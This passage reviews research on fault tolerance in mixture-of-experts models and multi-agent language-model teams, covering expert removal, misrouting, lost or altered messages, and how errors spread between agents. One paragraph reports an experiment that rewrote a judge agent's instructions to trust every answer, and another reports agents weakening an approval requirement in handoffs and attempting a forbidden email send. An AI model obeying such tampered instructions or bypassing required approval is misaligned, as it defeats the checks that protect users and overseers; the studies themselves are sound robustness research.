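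Mean loss is also a poor guide to whether a model still works. Removing the ten super experts from DeepSeek-R1 raised its loss on Wikipedia text by about 0.44 nats, nearly the same as removing seven experts from OLMoE's last layer. Yet DeepSeek-R1's average score on mathematics, science and programming fell from 76% to 2%, probably because each step in a long chain of reasoning builds on the ones before, so moderately worse predictions can ruin the answer. A rise of 0.083 nats may therefore be more harmful than it looks, at least for a model that writes long answers.

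Models can be designed to depend less on sinks. According to a survey, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash have a learned term that absorbs some of the attention that sinks would otherwise receive. LongCat-Flash's developers added a training penalty that suppresses both the sinks and the very large values. Losing a super expert might do less harm in such models, if they have super experts.

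### When the router chooses the wrong experts

A missing expert adds nothing to the state, while a wrongly chosen one causes a silent failure by adding an output that doesn't suit the token.

In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) replaced the experts that a small language model's router had selected for each token with experts from the middle of the router's ranking. The loss rose from 3.19 to 7.25 nats, so the probability of the right token fell by a factor of about 58 on (geometric) average.

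The team had also trained a second version of the model to cope better with misrouting. Their method keeps a running record of each expert's loss, and attributes more of a token's loss to an expert if its weight and output were large. Training then concentrates on the experts with the highest losses. Under normal routing, this version scored slightly better than the first on seven standard tests (55.2% against 54.0%). Under forced misrouting, its loss reached 7.07 nats. The extra loss from misrouting was 4.3% smaller than in the first version, but the right token was still about 49 times less probable than under normal routing.

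Teng and colleagues describe the swap as a realistic simulation of plausible but imperfect choices. It seems harsher, because it replaced all the selected experts for every token. A router that picked one unsuitable expert out of eight would presumably do much less damage. The result still shows that the experts in this model are not interchangeable, even though removing most of the experts in one layer of OLMoE does little harm.

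Routing to a few experts can also make a model more robust, as long as the router chooses the right ones. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) proved this in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* for a simple linear model whose input consists of separate parts. Only one part is relevant at any time, but random noise affects all of them. A dense predictor uses every part, so noise in the irrelevant parts affects its output, while an expert that uses only the relevant part avoids that noise.

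For example, suppose there are four parts, each relevant a quarter of the time, and the task is to recover the signal in the relevant one. If the signal has a variance of 8 and the noise in each part has a variance of 1, the formulas give a mean squared error of 2.67 for the best dense predictor and 0.89 for the experts. But an expert assigned to the wrong part receives only noise, and its error is 8.79. The experts therefore do worse than the dense predictor if the router is wrong more than about 22% of the time.

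Sun and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and also calculate a case in which a disturbance sends the input to the wrong expert. However, most of their analysis assumes a perfect router, as do their tests on artificial data, in which they supplied the correct choice of expert. In those tests, the experts classified 70% of noisy inputs correctly, compared with 61% for the dense model.

Two further experiments used learned routers. In the first, the team trained simple classifiers, some routed and some dense, on the internal states of T5, a small language model, then added noise to those states. The routed classifiers lost less accuracy on three of four data sets. For the fourth, a set of news articles, two tables in the paper contradict each other.

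The second experiment compared two image classifiers, a mixture-of-experts model and a dense model. They were about equally accurate on clean images, but with heavy noise the mixture-of-experts model was right 60% of the time and the dense model 47%. However, the mixture-of-experts model also used higher-resolution images and was trained with a different recipe, so the division into experts may account for only part of the gap.

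A router can also leave some experts too poorly trained to serve as spares. In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to withstand images that an attacker has subtly altered. Under one common method for spreading work among experts, the router still sent most images to a few of them, so the others received little training. Some of the overused experts resisted attacks better on their own than the complete model did with its router.

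### Training a network to do without some of its experts

A network that never has to work without an expert during training may come to rely on even that expert's small contributions. Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, found an extreme case of this in small networks they built to study the brain. Each network had three layers, and each layer had three experts: a small recurrent network, a larger one, and a connection that passes the input on unchanged. The networks learned 82 short tasks, such as comparing two stimuli after a delay.

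When the team blocked every expert whose weight was below 2.5%, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 16.4%, so the networks depended on these experts despite their small weights.

The remedy was expert dropout, which randomly switches off low-weight experts during training. An expert with a weight of 10% or more always stays on. Below that, the chance of being switched off rises linearly as the weight falls, reaching 40% at a weight of 5% and 80% at a weight of zero. Networks trained this way lost far less accuracy when the team blocked low-weight experts, falling from about 86% to between 74% and 78%.

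Expert dropout gave this protection but made the intact networks about 12 percentage points less accurate than those trained without it. On these figures, it is worthwhile only if the low-weight experts are unavailable more than about 17% of the time, and real systems should fail much less often than that. The loss of accuracy might be smaller in a large language model, where the state carries information past the experts anyway. In these small networks, information can bypass the two working experts only if the router gives weight to the third.

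### When a processor fails

So far a failed expert has meant one that outputs zero, which lets the rest of the model keep running, but hardware failures generally don't work this way. Large models have too many experts for one processor, so operators spread them over many, which is called expert parallelism. Each mixture-of-experts layer then needs two exchanges between processors, one to send each token's state to the processors that hold its experts and one to send the results back.

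These exchanges are collective steps, in which every processor in the group takes part and none can continue until it has received its share. If one processor stops responding, the whole group stalls unless special provisions are in place, even if the others work perfectly and hold nearly all of the experts. The link to an expert may be optional for the model's output, but the link to that expert's processor is a dependency link for the hardware.

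The group is a series system, so it fails more often as it grows. If each processor fails once in 50,000 hours on average, a group of 320 has a failure about every six and a half days. If each failure stops the group for ten minutes, the group loses about 0.1% of its working time. An operator could instead run ten separate groups of 32 processors, each with a complete copy of the model. The total number of failures would be the same, but each would stop only a tenth of the processors, reducing the lost work to about 0.01%. However, each processor would need more memory because it would have to hold ten times as many experts.

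Recovery time depends on what the operator has prepared. If other processors already hold copies of the lost experts, the system only has to detect the failure, form a new group of processors and redirect the tokens. Otherwise, users have to wait while the system loads the experts from storage onto a spare processor.

A system could also continue without the lost experts, but the OLMoE results are weak evidence that this is safe. Suppose a model has 48 layers with 128 experts each, selects eight experts per token in each layer, and is spread evenly over 32 processors. If one processor fails, every layer loses four experts. If the router uses all experts equally, a token loses at least one of its eight experts in about 23% of the layers, or 11 of the 48. The loss in each layer is small, but it affects every token and many layers at once, which differs from what Engmann and colleagues tested.

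The failed processor may also hold a super expert. If a model has three, placed at random, the chance is about 9%, far higher than the chance that a small random sample of experts includes one. Su and colleagues found that a model's super experts stay the same across kinds of text and after further training, so an operator can identify them in advance. Keeping copies of three experts out of 6,144 on other processors would take very little extra memory.

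### Overlap and separation

The experiment that most resembles losing a server removed whole language models. *Mixture of Thoughts* (Fein-Ashley, Parikh and colleagues, 2025) combined seven models of similar size. For each question, a router selects three of them, and the one with the highest score writes the answer, reading the internal states of the other two at eight points along the way.

The team simulated a server failure by removing one model at a time, without retraining the router or the connections. Average accuracy on five tests was 60.53% with all seven models.

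| Model removed | Its accuracy alone | Accuracy of the other six together | Drop (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 44.22% | 59.96% | 0.57 |
| Dolphin-2.6-Mistral | 50.86% | 59.73% | 0.80 |
| Chinese-Mistral | 42.60% | 59.65% | 0.88 |
| MetaMath-Mistral | 50.28% | 59.62% | 0.91 |
| Zephyr-7B | 43.13% | 59.36% | 1.17 |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.06% | 59.21% | 1.32 |
| Dolphin-2.9-Llama-3 | 54.56% | 59.08% | 1.45 |

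The mean drop is about 1.0 point. The paper reports an average of 0.57, but that is the smallest drop in its table. Either way, the system tolerates the loss of any one model well, provided that it is notified of the loss.

The drops suggest that overlap between models accounts for much of this tolerance. Removing one of the five Mistral versions lowers the score by an average of 0.87 points, compared with 1.39 for removing one of the two Llama models, each of which has only one close relative among the seven. This evidence is suggestive at most, because there are only two Llama models and one of them is the strongest in the pool.

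MetaMath, a specialist model tuned for mathematics, solves 70% of a set of school-level problems alone, while Zephyr solves 33%. Yet removing MetaMath lowers the models' combined score on those problems by only 0.75 points, while removing Zephyr lowers it by 1.05. The strongest Llama model also solves 70% of the problems, so it can compensate for the loss of MetaMath.

The exchange between the models mattered more than any single model. Fein-Ashley and colleagues trained another version in which the answering model could not read the others' states, and its accuracy was 58.06%, lower than that of every six-model team in the table. In this system, cutting the links between models to contain failures would reduce performance more than the failures themselves would.

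Experts in the same layer don't use each other's outputs, so a missing expert can't disturb the others in its layer. But its absence changes the state that every later layer takes as input, so later layers aren't protected. Separation also keeps out noise when the router chooses correctly, but it makes the router's mistakes harmful.

Two of the experiments come close to isolating the effect of overlap, because they compare experts that are equally separate. Super experts have no more direct contact with their neighbours than other experts do, but nothing else in the model performs their function, and losing a few of them ruins the model. Cook and colleagues' networks had three experts per layer with and without dropout, but only the networks trained with dropout, which had learned to work without some of their experts, kept most of their accuracy when those experts were blocked.

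## Messages between agents that are lost, cut short or altered

In a team of agents, most links between modules are messages. A message can be lost, cut short or altered even when the agents at both ends are working. Network protocols check data for damage and resend lost pieces, but they cover only the trip between two machines. If a program drops half of a message before sending it, the other half arrives undamaged and passes the network's checks.

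In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of agents more than 29,000 times to study the effects of message faults. They used fault injection, which means causing chosen faults on purpose.

### Three workflows and six faults

The 100 tasks came from five sources. Three were simulated websites: an online shop, the shop's administration pages ("Admin") and a copy of the forum Reddit. The other two were SWE-bench, which consists of real software problems to fix, and TheAgentCompany, a set of office tasks. Each task ran on three language models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B) and in three workflows:

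- **Sequential.** A Planner sends a request to a Worker. The Worker gathers evidence and hands it to a Verifier, which checks it and passes it to a Decision agent.
- **Flat.** This is the same chain with one extra link, which carries a second copy of the Worker's evidence straight to the Decision agent.
- **Hierarchical.** A Supervisor gives the task to the Worker, receives the evidence, and does the checking and deciding itself.

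The name "Flat" suggests a group of equals who all exchange messages, but this workflow is a chain with a bypass around the Verifier.

Faults could occur at three points: the request for work, the observation that a tool or website returns, and the handoff of finished evidence. The main experiment used six faults. One was the loss of the request. The other five affected the handoff: it was lost, missed its deadline, lost part of its content, had its content altered, or was replaced by an outdated message. With three repetitions, there were 16,200 planned runs with a fault, and 15,882 of them got far enough for the fault to take effect.

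Each task had its own test of success. For tasks that depend on evidence, the test could also require the delivered evidence to support the answer. In one Reddit run, the message to the Verifier lacked three required pieces of evidence, so the run counted as a failure even though the final answer was correct. This standard makes sense if someone needs to be able to check the answer later, but it means that some recorded failures would look like successes to a user who saw only the answer.

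### Where the second path helps

Of the 15,882 runs with a fault, 80.2% failed. Flat succeeded in 53.0% of its runs, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical, but its advantage depends almost entirely on where the fault occurs.

| Fault | Flat's lead over Sequential (percentage points) | Flat's lead over Hierarchical (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff lost | 66.5 | 66.6 |
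| Handoff altered | 42.3 | 41.3 |
| Observation lost | under 1 | under 1 |
| Observation altered | under 1 | under 1 |
| Request lost | under 1 | under 1 |

The two paths split only after the Worker has finished, so a request or observation lost before then is missing from both. If the handoff to the Verifier is lost, the Decision agent still has its own copy. It is then like a node with redundant dependencies, which needs only one of its suppliers.

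By design, no handoff fault in the main experiment could damage this copy, because the direct link carries the evidence as it was before the injected fault. A real second path, however, might fail for the same reason as the first. The 66 points therefore measure the benefit of an intact second path, but give little indication of how often a second path would be intact.

The choice of faults also inflates Flat's lead of about 50 points in the pooled figures, because five of the six faults affect the handoff. A plain average of the five rows in the table, only two of which concern the handoff, gives a lead of about 22 points. With lost requests alone, the lead would be close to zero.

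Hierarchical did as badly as Sequential because it also has only one path for the evidence. Huang et al., in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, found that a hierarchical structure lost the least performance, 5.5%, but they made the agents faulty rather than the messages, and two of the agents in their hierarchy could also message each other.

### A second chance to get the information

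A system can also recover from a lost message by obtaining the same information again. This is clearest in the Admin tasks, because the Worker goes through many pages and tables before handing over its evidence. The next table gives success rates with DeepSeek when a message was lost, counting only tasks that the system solved when nothing went wrong.

| Message lost | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
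|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Observation | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
| Handoff | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

Zhou and colleagues examined 110 of the Sequential and Hierarchical runs in which observations were lost. In 82 of them, the agents later received another table, and 74 of these runs succeeded. In the other 28, the agents received no further table, and every run failed. The Worker has stopped using its tools by the time of the handoff, so no later table can replace information lost at that point.

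On Reddit, SWE-bench and TheAgentCompany, the agents never tried to recover the missing information, and every matched run with a lost request or observation failed. A developer could presumably have prevented some of these failures by having the waiting agent ask again, without a second path.

Changing the language model helped much less than changing the workflow. Across 1,408 comparable cases, using a different model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to the Flat workflow rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. This is expected for lost messages, since even a more capable model can't read a message that never arrived. The models did differ when some usable information remained. In Flat, faults ruined between 37% and 62% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded, depending on the model, compared with about 97% for every model in the other two workflows.

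### Silent failure

Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failed runs, about two-thirds of all failures. In 20.7% of these runs, the failure was silent, meaning there was no immediate signal of the error. This share differed greatly between faults.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the handoff missing | 76.2% |
| Handoff altered | 26.3% |
| Outdated message instead of the handoff | 10.0% |
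| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Handoff lost or past its deadline | 0% |

Suppose an agent is waiting for sales figures from three regions. If no message comes, the agent can't write its report, and a simple timer reveals the problem. If a message comes with figures for only two regions, the agent stops waiting and can write a fluent report that omits the third. The agent can notice the gap only if it already knows to expect three figures, because messages in ordinary language seldom list what they should contain.

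The overall share of silent failures, 20.7%, depends on the mix of faults, as do the pooled success rates. Messages with missing parts account for 69.6% of the silent failures. Without that fault, the share would be about 8%.

The second path barely reduced silent failure. In the runs with complete records, Sequential failed 94.6% of the time and Flat 32.1%, but silent failures occurred in 17.6% of all Sequential runs and 16.6% of all Flat runs. Nearly all of the improvement came from having fewer failures that someone would have noticed anyway. Silent failures made up less than a fifth of the failures in Sequential and more than half in Flat. For a user who can retry after an error message, Flat is therefore a smaller improvement than its success rate suggests.

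### When part of a message is worse than none

In the Flat workflow, an incomplete handoff can do more harm than a missing one. The next table compares success rates for Flat. The second column gives the range across the three models, counting only tasks that the system could solve without a fault.

| Tasks | Handoff lost | Part of the handoff missing | Handoff altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 79–100% | 0% | 96.9% |
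| TheAgentCompany | 43–100% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Reddit | 93–100% | 2.3% | 33.3% |
| Shopping | 0–53% | 47.0% | 0.4% |

On SWE-bench, most runs succeeded when the Verifier received nothing, and none did when it received part of the evidence. The tasks can't have been too hard, because 96.9% of runs with altered content succeeded. In every case, the Decision agent also had a complete copy of the evidence from its direct link.

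A likely explanation is that an empty link leaves the Decision agent with only one version of the evidence to use. When the Verifier accepts an incomplete version, the Decision agent has two, one of them with the Verifier's approval. The strict test of success probably also contributes, since SWE-bench, TheAgentCompany and Reddit all required explicit evidence for the final decision. Either way, a second path is of limited use unless the receiver has a way to tell which version to trust.

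No single fault is the worst for every kind of task. In shopping tasks, altered evidence made almost every run fail, though the agents may already have completed the purchase or other action before the fault changed the evidence for it.

### Altered messages without a network fault

Zhou and colleagues also disturbed the network itself in 3,600 runs to see which faults reach the agents. In 36% of the runs, none of the outcomes they tracked changed for the receiving agent. A fixed delay made some messages late and caused others to miss their deadline. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept altered content. Duplicated packets never produced a duplicate message, but automatic retries did every time.

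Network faults mostly delay or lose messages, so altered content must have other sources. One is the software that stores, matches and forwards messages, which may attach an old reply to a new request. Another is the agents' own writing. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) examines handoffs that still mention a binding condition but weaken it. In its example, a reviewer points out that an email lacks approval. The handoff would pass a check for whether it mentions approval, but it describes the approval as a formality that should not hold up the deadline, and the next agent tries to send the email.

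After authorization checks were added, agents took far fewer forbidden actions, but the handoffs were as distorted as before. A blocked action therefore doesn't show that the instruction reached the agent intact.

### Resending and checking

In a separate study of 1,098 runs, Zhou and colleagues tested two kinds of protection. The first resends lost messages and ignores duplicates, so that agents carry out each action exactly once. The second checks whether the evidence is complete and belongs to the right item, and fetches it again if not.

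| Fault | No protection | Resending and ignoring duplicates | Checking the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message lost or duplicated | 0% | 100% | little or no help |
| Part of the content missing | 55.6% | little or no help | 100% |
| Evidence about the wrong item | 50.0% | little or no help | 100% |

Of the 106 runs that failed without protection, resending rescued 72 and checking rescued the other 34. No run could be rescued by both methods. Resending doesn't help when a message arrives incomplete, because the sender's software treats it as delivered. When a message is lost, there is nothing to check.

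The results on Reddit are less perfect and probably more typical. Checking raised success from 44.4% to 77.8% when content was missing, and from 33.3% to 77.8% when it was altered. The agents also solved 77.8% of these tasks when messages had no faults, so checking removed the damage but didn't make the agents better at the tasks.

Checking works only if the new evidence arrives by a path that the fault hasn't reached. Zhou and colleagues tested this by corrupting more and more of the paths. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded.

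| What the fault corrupts | Sequential, unprotected | Sequential, both protections | Flat, unprotected | Flat, both protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first handoff | 0 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| The first handoff and every later delivery of the evidence to the Verifier | 0 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Every path, including the direct link | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, neither the protections nor the second path helps, because sending another copy of corrupted evidence repeats the error. The scores of 18 out of 18 in other rows are less certain than they look, because a system that works only 85% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 18 times in a row.

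Checking can also reveal errors that the final result hides. In one set of Flat runs without protection, every run succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted wrong evidence. Those runs succeeded because of the direct link. A developer who looked only at outcomes would have no reason to repair the first path until the direct link failed too.

Checking added little overhead because the system fetched evidence again only after a failed check. Compared with fetching it again every time, this saved two requests per undisturbed run, or 13% to 15% of the total. Writing the check is harder, since someone has to specify in advance what complete evidence looks like. This is easier for a price or an order number than for a summary of a long discussion.

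### Duplicates, loops and missing details

The results in *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) seem at first to contradict these findings. The researchers injected 15 types of fault into three existing systems and found communication faults the least harmful. MetaGPT, a team of agents that writes code, still solved more than 93% of the tasks it had solved without faults.

The two studies mean different things by a communication fault. Jia and colleagues duplicated messages, sent them back to their sender, or sent them to agents who didn't need them, but never dropped a message or changed its content. They could inject these faults in only one of the three systems, MetaGPT, whose software filters out duplicates and loops before any agent sees them. Zhou and colleagues' system had no such filter until they added one, and duplicates made every unprotected run fail. Both results suggest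 that ordinary software can handle this kind of fault if developers write the filter.

In the same study, Jia and colleagues also deleted essential details from an agent's output, a fault closer to a message with missing content. MetaGPT kept more than 90% of its successes, while Camel, a pair of agents that shops on a simulated website, kept about 67%. MetaGPT stores messages in a shared pool, where later agents can look up what the latest message lacks. Camel's agents have only their conversation with each other. The pool therefore has the same role as Flat's direct link, although all agents depend on it.

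Some of this gap may be due to chance. Jia and colleagues ran each task once, and Camel solved only 33% to 38% of its tasks even without faults. An agent that succeeds so rarely may well fail a task it solved the first time, even if the fault had no effect, and that failure would still be counted as damage from the fault. MetaGPT solved 89% to 99% of its tasks, so chance is a much smaller problem there. The paper's main claim, that designs with a loop for checking and revising neutralize over 40% of the faults that make linear workflows collapse, also calls for caution, because the systems it compares do different work as well.

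An agent that checks other agents' work can also fail. In Table-Critic, a system that answers questions about tables, a judge reviews each answer and sends bad ones back for revision. Jia and colleagues changed the judge's instructions to tell it to trust every answer, then inserted errors. With the model DeepSeek-V3, the system kept 70.6% of its successes, because the judge often did not follow the new instruction. With the stronger GPT-5, it kept 6.3%. An agent that checks evidence therefore needs its own instructions protected, and this can matter more when the model follows instructions more reliably.

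### Faults in the model's replies

AgentChaos (2026), a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues, changes the replies that agents receive from their language model, before the agents send messages to each other. A shortened reply can then become a shortened message to the next agent. The tool's 65 fault settings include server errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length, and garbled characters.

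Replies that were cut short did the most damage, and the diagnostic methods that the team tested identified them correctly only 4.3% of the time. Server errors and timeouts looked more severe, but agents' software usually noticed them and tried again. Garbled text lowered success by less than 7 points, although the AgentChaos documentation groups it with the faults hardest to detect. Perhaps it is easy to recognize as garbled.

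In the tool's results for the programming test HumanEval, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 as the language models, systems that aren't simple chains again did better than simple chains.

| System | Points lost with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Points lost with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 |
| AutoGen (conversation) | 19.4 | 21.4 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.5 | 23.5 |

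The pipeline ranks last with all four models tested, but the order of the other three systems is reversed with GPT-5.2. The project page states that the ranking is identical for all four models and concludes that architecture determines robustness. The results support the narrower claim that a pipeline is fragile, particularly at the start, where a single fault caused a loss of up to 84 points.

These results don't show whether dividing a system into agents makes it more or less robust. The one single-agent system in the study lost only 0.87 points, but it ran on a different test from the other systems, SWE-bench Pro, and its score may have had less room to fall.

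The difference between visible and silent faults also appears in the links between agents and tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agent configurations, with ten trials for each fault. They passed 92% of trials when the tool call itself failed, but only 48% when the call worked and returned bad data. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested whether language models could diagnose faults afterwards, using 275 records of agent runs, most of them with a hidden fault. The models were poor at identifying the type of fault and its location, though for some faults they did better when they could compare the record with one from a normal run.

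### How often messages fail

All these failure rates apply to runs in which researchers caused a fault. If a fault occurred in one run in 1,000, and 80% of those runs failed, such faults would add fewer than one failure per 1,000 runs. Most agent teams fail far more often than that for other reasons.

The researchers also chose the faults and their frequencies themselves. *MA-Mesh* (2026), for example, gives each agent a 20% chance of each of three kinds of fault and ensures that at least one agent is affected in every run. This is useful for comparing designs under stress, but it doesn't estimate what happens in service. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) takes the better approach of basing its mix of faults on incidents from 1,774 software repositories. However, it covers calls to tools, and the right mix for messages between agents could be quite different.

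The limited evidence from ordinary failures suggests problems with the content of messages rather than their delivery. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study in which about one in three failures of agent teams came from poor coordination, such as agents withholding information, failing to ask for clarification, or acting against their own stated reasoning. In these cases, every message may have arrived exactly as sent.

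## Wrong answers that spread from agent to agent

A wrong answer can do harm even when it reaches another agent exactly as the sender wrote it. Seeing another agent's answer may help an agent notice its own mistake, but it may also lead the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Each additional link in a team creates more opportunities for both.

### When one error leads to another

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) uses a method from epidemiology to calculate when copied mistakes multiply. It tracks a single false claim through a team of agents, each of which has not received the claim, has received it without repeating it, repeats it as true, or has rejected it and still has the evidence against it. An agent that loses this evidence can accept the claim again.

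The spread of the claim depends on three quantities:

- Exposure, τ, is the average number of times an agent passes the claim along one link before a correction stops it. If the agent repeats the claim 0.6 times an hour on each link and believes it for 12 minutes, τ is 0.12.
- Adoption, q, is the chance that an exposure leads the recipient to repeat the claim. If 80% of agents don't already have the correction, and 5 in 12 of those adopt the claim instead of rejecting it, q is 1/3.
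- The number of neighbours, k, is the number of agents that receive the sender's messages.

Multiplying them gives the average number of agents that adopt the claim directly from one agent that repeats it:

R_err = q × τ × k

The threshold for R_err is 1, as in the counting argument for percolation. At an R_err of 0.5, the claim dies out after reaching about two agents in total, while at 2, the number of agents holding the claim doubles at each step until few are left without it. Checking facts in advance or rejecting a claim before repeating it lowers R_err by reducing q, and correcting an agent sooner lowers it by reducing τ.

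When agents have different numbers of neighbours, the largest eigenvalue of the table of links replaces k. Suppose an orchestrator exchanges messages with 31 workers that have no other links. The orchestrator passes an error to 31qτ workers on average, and each of them passes it back qτ times on average. The error therefore multiplies by 31(qτ)² every two steps, or by about 5.6qτ per step. Agents in this team have fewer than two links on average, so using that average as k would badly understate the risk.

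*From Spark to Fire* (2026) presents a separate model that leads to a condition of the same form, in which an error grows if the adoption rate times the largest eigenvalue exceeds the correction rate. The model's curves closely followed the spread of errors in teams arranged as a star, a chain and a mesh. However, the researchers fitted the rates to each arrangement separately, so the close fit doesn't show that rates from one team would predict the spread in another.

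### A team of 32 agents

Niu and colleagues also use a formula for the benefit of links. They assume that each agent takes a majority vote over its own and its neighbours' answers, and that the agents make mistakes independently. If each agent is right 65% of the time, two neighbours raise an agent's accuracy to 72%, and 16 neighbours raise it to 90%.

In the paper's example, a team has 32 agents, every agent must reach 90% accuracy, and τ is 0.12. The table shows what these conditions allow if all agents have the same number of neighbours.

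| Chance of adoption (q) | R_err with 16 neighbours | R_err with 31 neighbours | Numbers of neighbours that meet both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 16 to 31 |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 1.24 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | 2.48 | none |

If agents rarely adopt errors, any network with enough links for accuracy is also safe. If they adopt a third of the errors, the network must be neither too sparse nor too dense. If they adopt two-thirds, no network of these agents can be both accurate and safe. Giving some agents more links than others doesn't help, because R_err is lowest when every agent has exactly the minimum number of neighbours.

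More accurate agents can make an impossible case possible. If each agent were right 80% of the time instead of 65%, four neighbours would be enough for 90% accuracy, and R_err would be 0.32 even at the highest adoption rate in the table.

The two halves of the calculation assume different kinds of agent. An agent that took a majority vote over 17 answers would not adopt a claim just because one neighbour repeated it. If one of its 16 neighbours were certain to be wrong, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 84%. The vote also improves accuracy much less if the agents tend to make the same mistakes. The example shows how accuracy and containment can conflict, but 16 and 24 are not targets for a real team.

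Niu and colleagues also simulated how the claim spread, without the vote, in networks of 32 agents. They ran each setting 500 times and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents adopted the claim.

| Chance of adoption (q) | Neighbours | R_err | Runs with an outbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 16 | 0.64 | 4.6% |
| 1/3 | 30 | 1.20 | 19.6% |
| 2/3 | 16 | 1.28 | 26.6% |
| 2/3 | 30 | 2.40 | 58.4% |

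In a team of this size, an R_err of 1 is only a rough threshold. Some errors spread widely when R_err is below 1, and many die out by chance when it is above 1.

### When each sender has a fixed budget

The result so far assumes that an extra link doesn't weaken the existing ones. Suppose instead that each agent can pass on a claim only b times in total, however many neighbours it has. Each link then carries b/k exposures, and the number of neighbours cancels out:

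R_err = q × (b/k) × k = qb

Adding links no longer affects whether an error starts to multiply. With b = 1.8, R_err is 0.3, 0.6 or 1.2 for the three adoption rates, in both sparse and dense networks. The size of an outbreak can still depend on the topology. At the highest adoption rate, the share of simulated runs with an outbreak varied between 15.8% and 28.2% as the number of neighbours changed.

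Which version applies depends on how agents communicate. An agent that posts its full answer to a shared channel exposes every reader equally, so total exposure grows with the number of readers. An agent that can send only three messages, to recipients chosen at random, exposes at most three others. But this limit also reduces the number of answers each agent receives, which conflicts with the accuracy half of the model, where every neighbour provides a complete answer.

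### A test with six agents

Niu and colleagues then tried a real language model, grok-4.3. They connected six copies of it in three different networks, giving each copy two neighbours (a ring), four, or five (a complete network). The 36 tasks were two-choice questions about invented facts. In each trial, one agent started with the wrong answer and sent it to its neighbours.

| Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error directly | Share of exposed neighbours that adopted it |
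|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1.333 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1.667 | 1/3 |

The researchers had built the adoption rate of one-third into the test. Each of the six agents had a private source with the correct answer and a displayed reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. The wrong answer from a neighbour had a displayed reliability of 0.80. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the source with the higher displayed reliability, and it answered that it was unsure when the two were equal. Only two of the six agents, those with sources at 0.74 and 0.78, adopted the error. Multiplying one-third by 2, 4 and 5 gives the middle column without running the model.

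The test therefore confirms that grok-4.3 can follow a rule about reliability, and that adoptions increase with the number of neighbours when it does. It doesn't measure how often agents accept a wrong answer when they have no reliability score to follow.

On 12 of the tasks, the team let the error spread until it stopped. It reached an average of 1.00 other agents in the ring and 1.67 in both denser networks. In the ring, agents with reliable sources sometimes kept the error from reaching an agent that would have accepted it. When each agent had four neighbours, the error could reach every agent that would accept it, so a fifth neighbour made no difference.

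### Random answers and consistent errors

Experiments on real teams of agents seem to give conflicting results on whether links help. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that teams with more agents and more links were more resilient. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that dense networks spread errors more and that moderately sparse ones were the most accurate. One reason for the difference is that the two papers covered different faults.

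In *ResMAS*, agents discuss a question for three rounds and then take a majority vote. In each round, each agent has a probability p of giving a random answer. Random answers rarely agree. Suppose 20 agents choose among ten options, and 16 of them answer at random. Each option gets 1.6 random votes on average, so four working agents who agree on the right option can easily win. If the 16 faulty agents all gave the same wrong answer, they would outvote the four. An agent that fails in one round can also recover in the next by reading its neighbours' answers, and more links give it more answers to read.

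Shen and colleagues studied a consistent error instead. They gave a team of six GPT-3.5 agents 500 general-knowledge questions that it normally answered correctly, instructed one agent to give a wrong answer, and checked whether the team's final answer changed. They then gave one agent the right answer to 500 questions that the team normally got wrong. Connecting the agents in a chain reduced the effect of the wrong answer by up to 19% compared with a complete network. A complete network increased the effect of the right answer by 10.5%.

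The true differences were probably larger, because the score divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links, which lowers the scores of dense networks. By a rough calculation without this adjustment, one agent changed the team's answer about twice as often in the complete network as in the chain, whether the agent was right or wrong. The best density therefore depends on whether agents more often mislead a team that would have been right or correct one that would have been wrong.

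The claim that links raise resilience also needs some qualification. It comes from tests of 30 random networks on a chess task. The next table shows the same paper's resilience scores for networks designed with its own method, tested on a set of mathematics problems. Each score is the average accuracy as p goes from 0 to 1, divided by the accuracy without faults.

| Agents | One link per agent | Two links per agent | Three links per agent |
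|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.813 | 0.807 | 0.806 |
| 15 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.837 |
| 20 | 0.849 | 0.856 | 0.853 |

Adding agents helped, although the designed networks showed no clear benefit from it on the chess task. Tripling the number of links made almost no difference.

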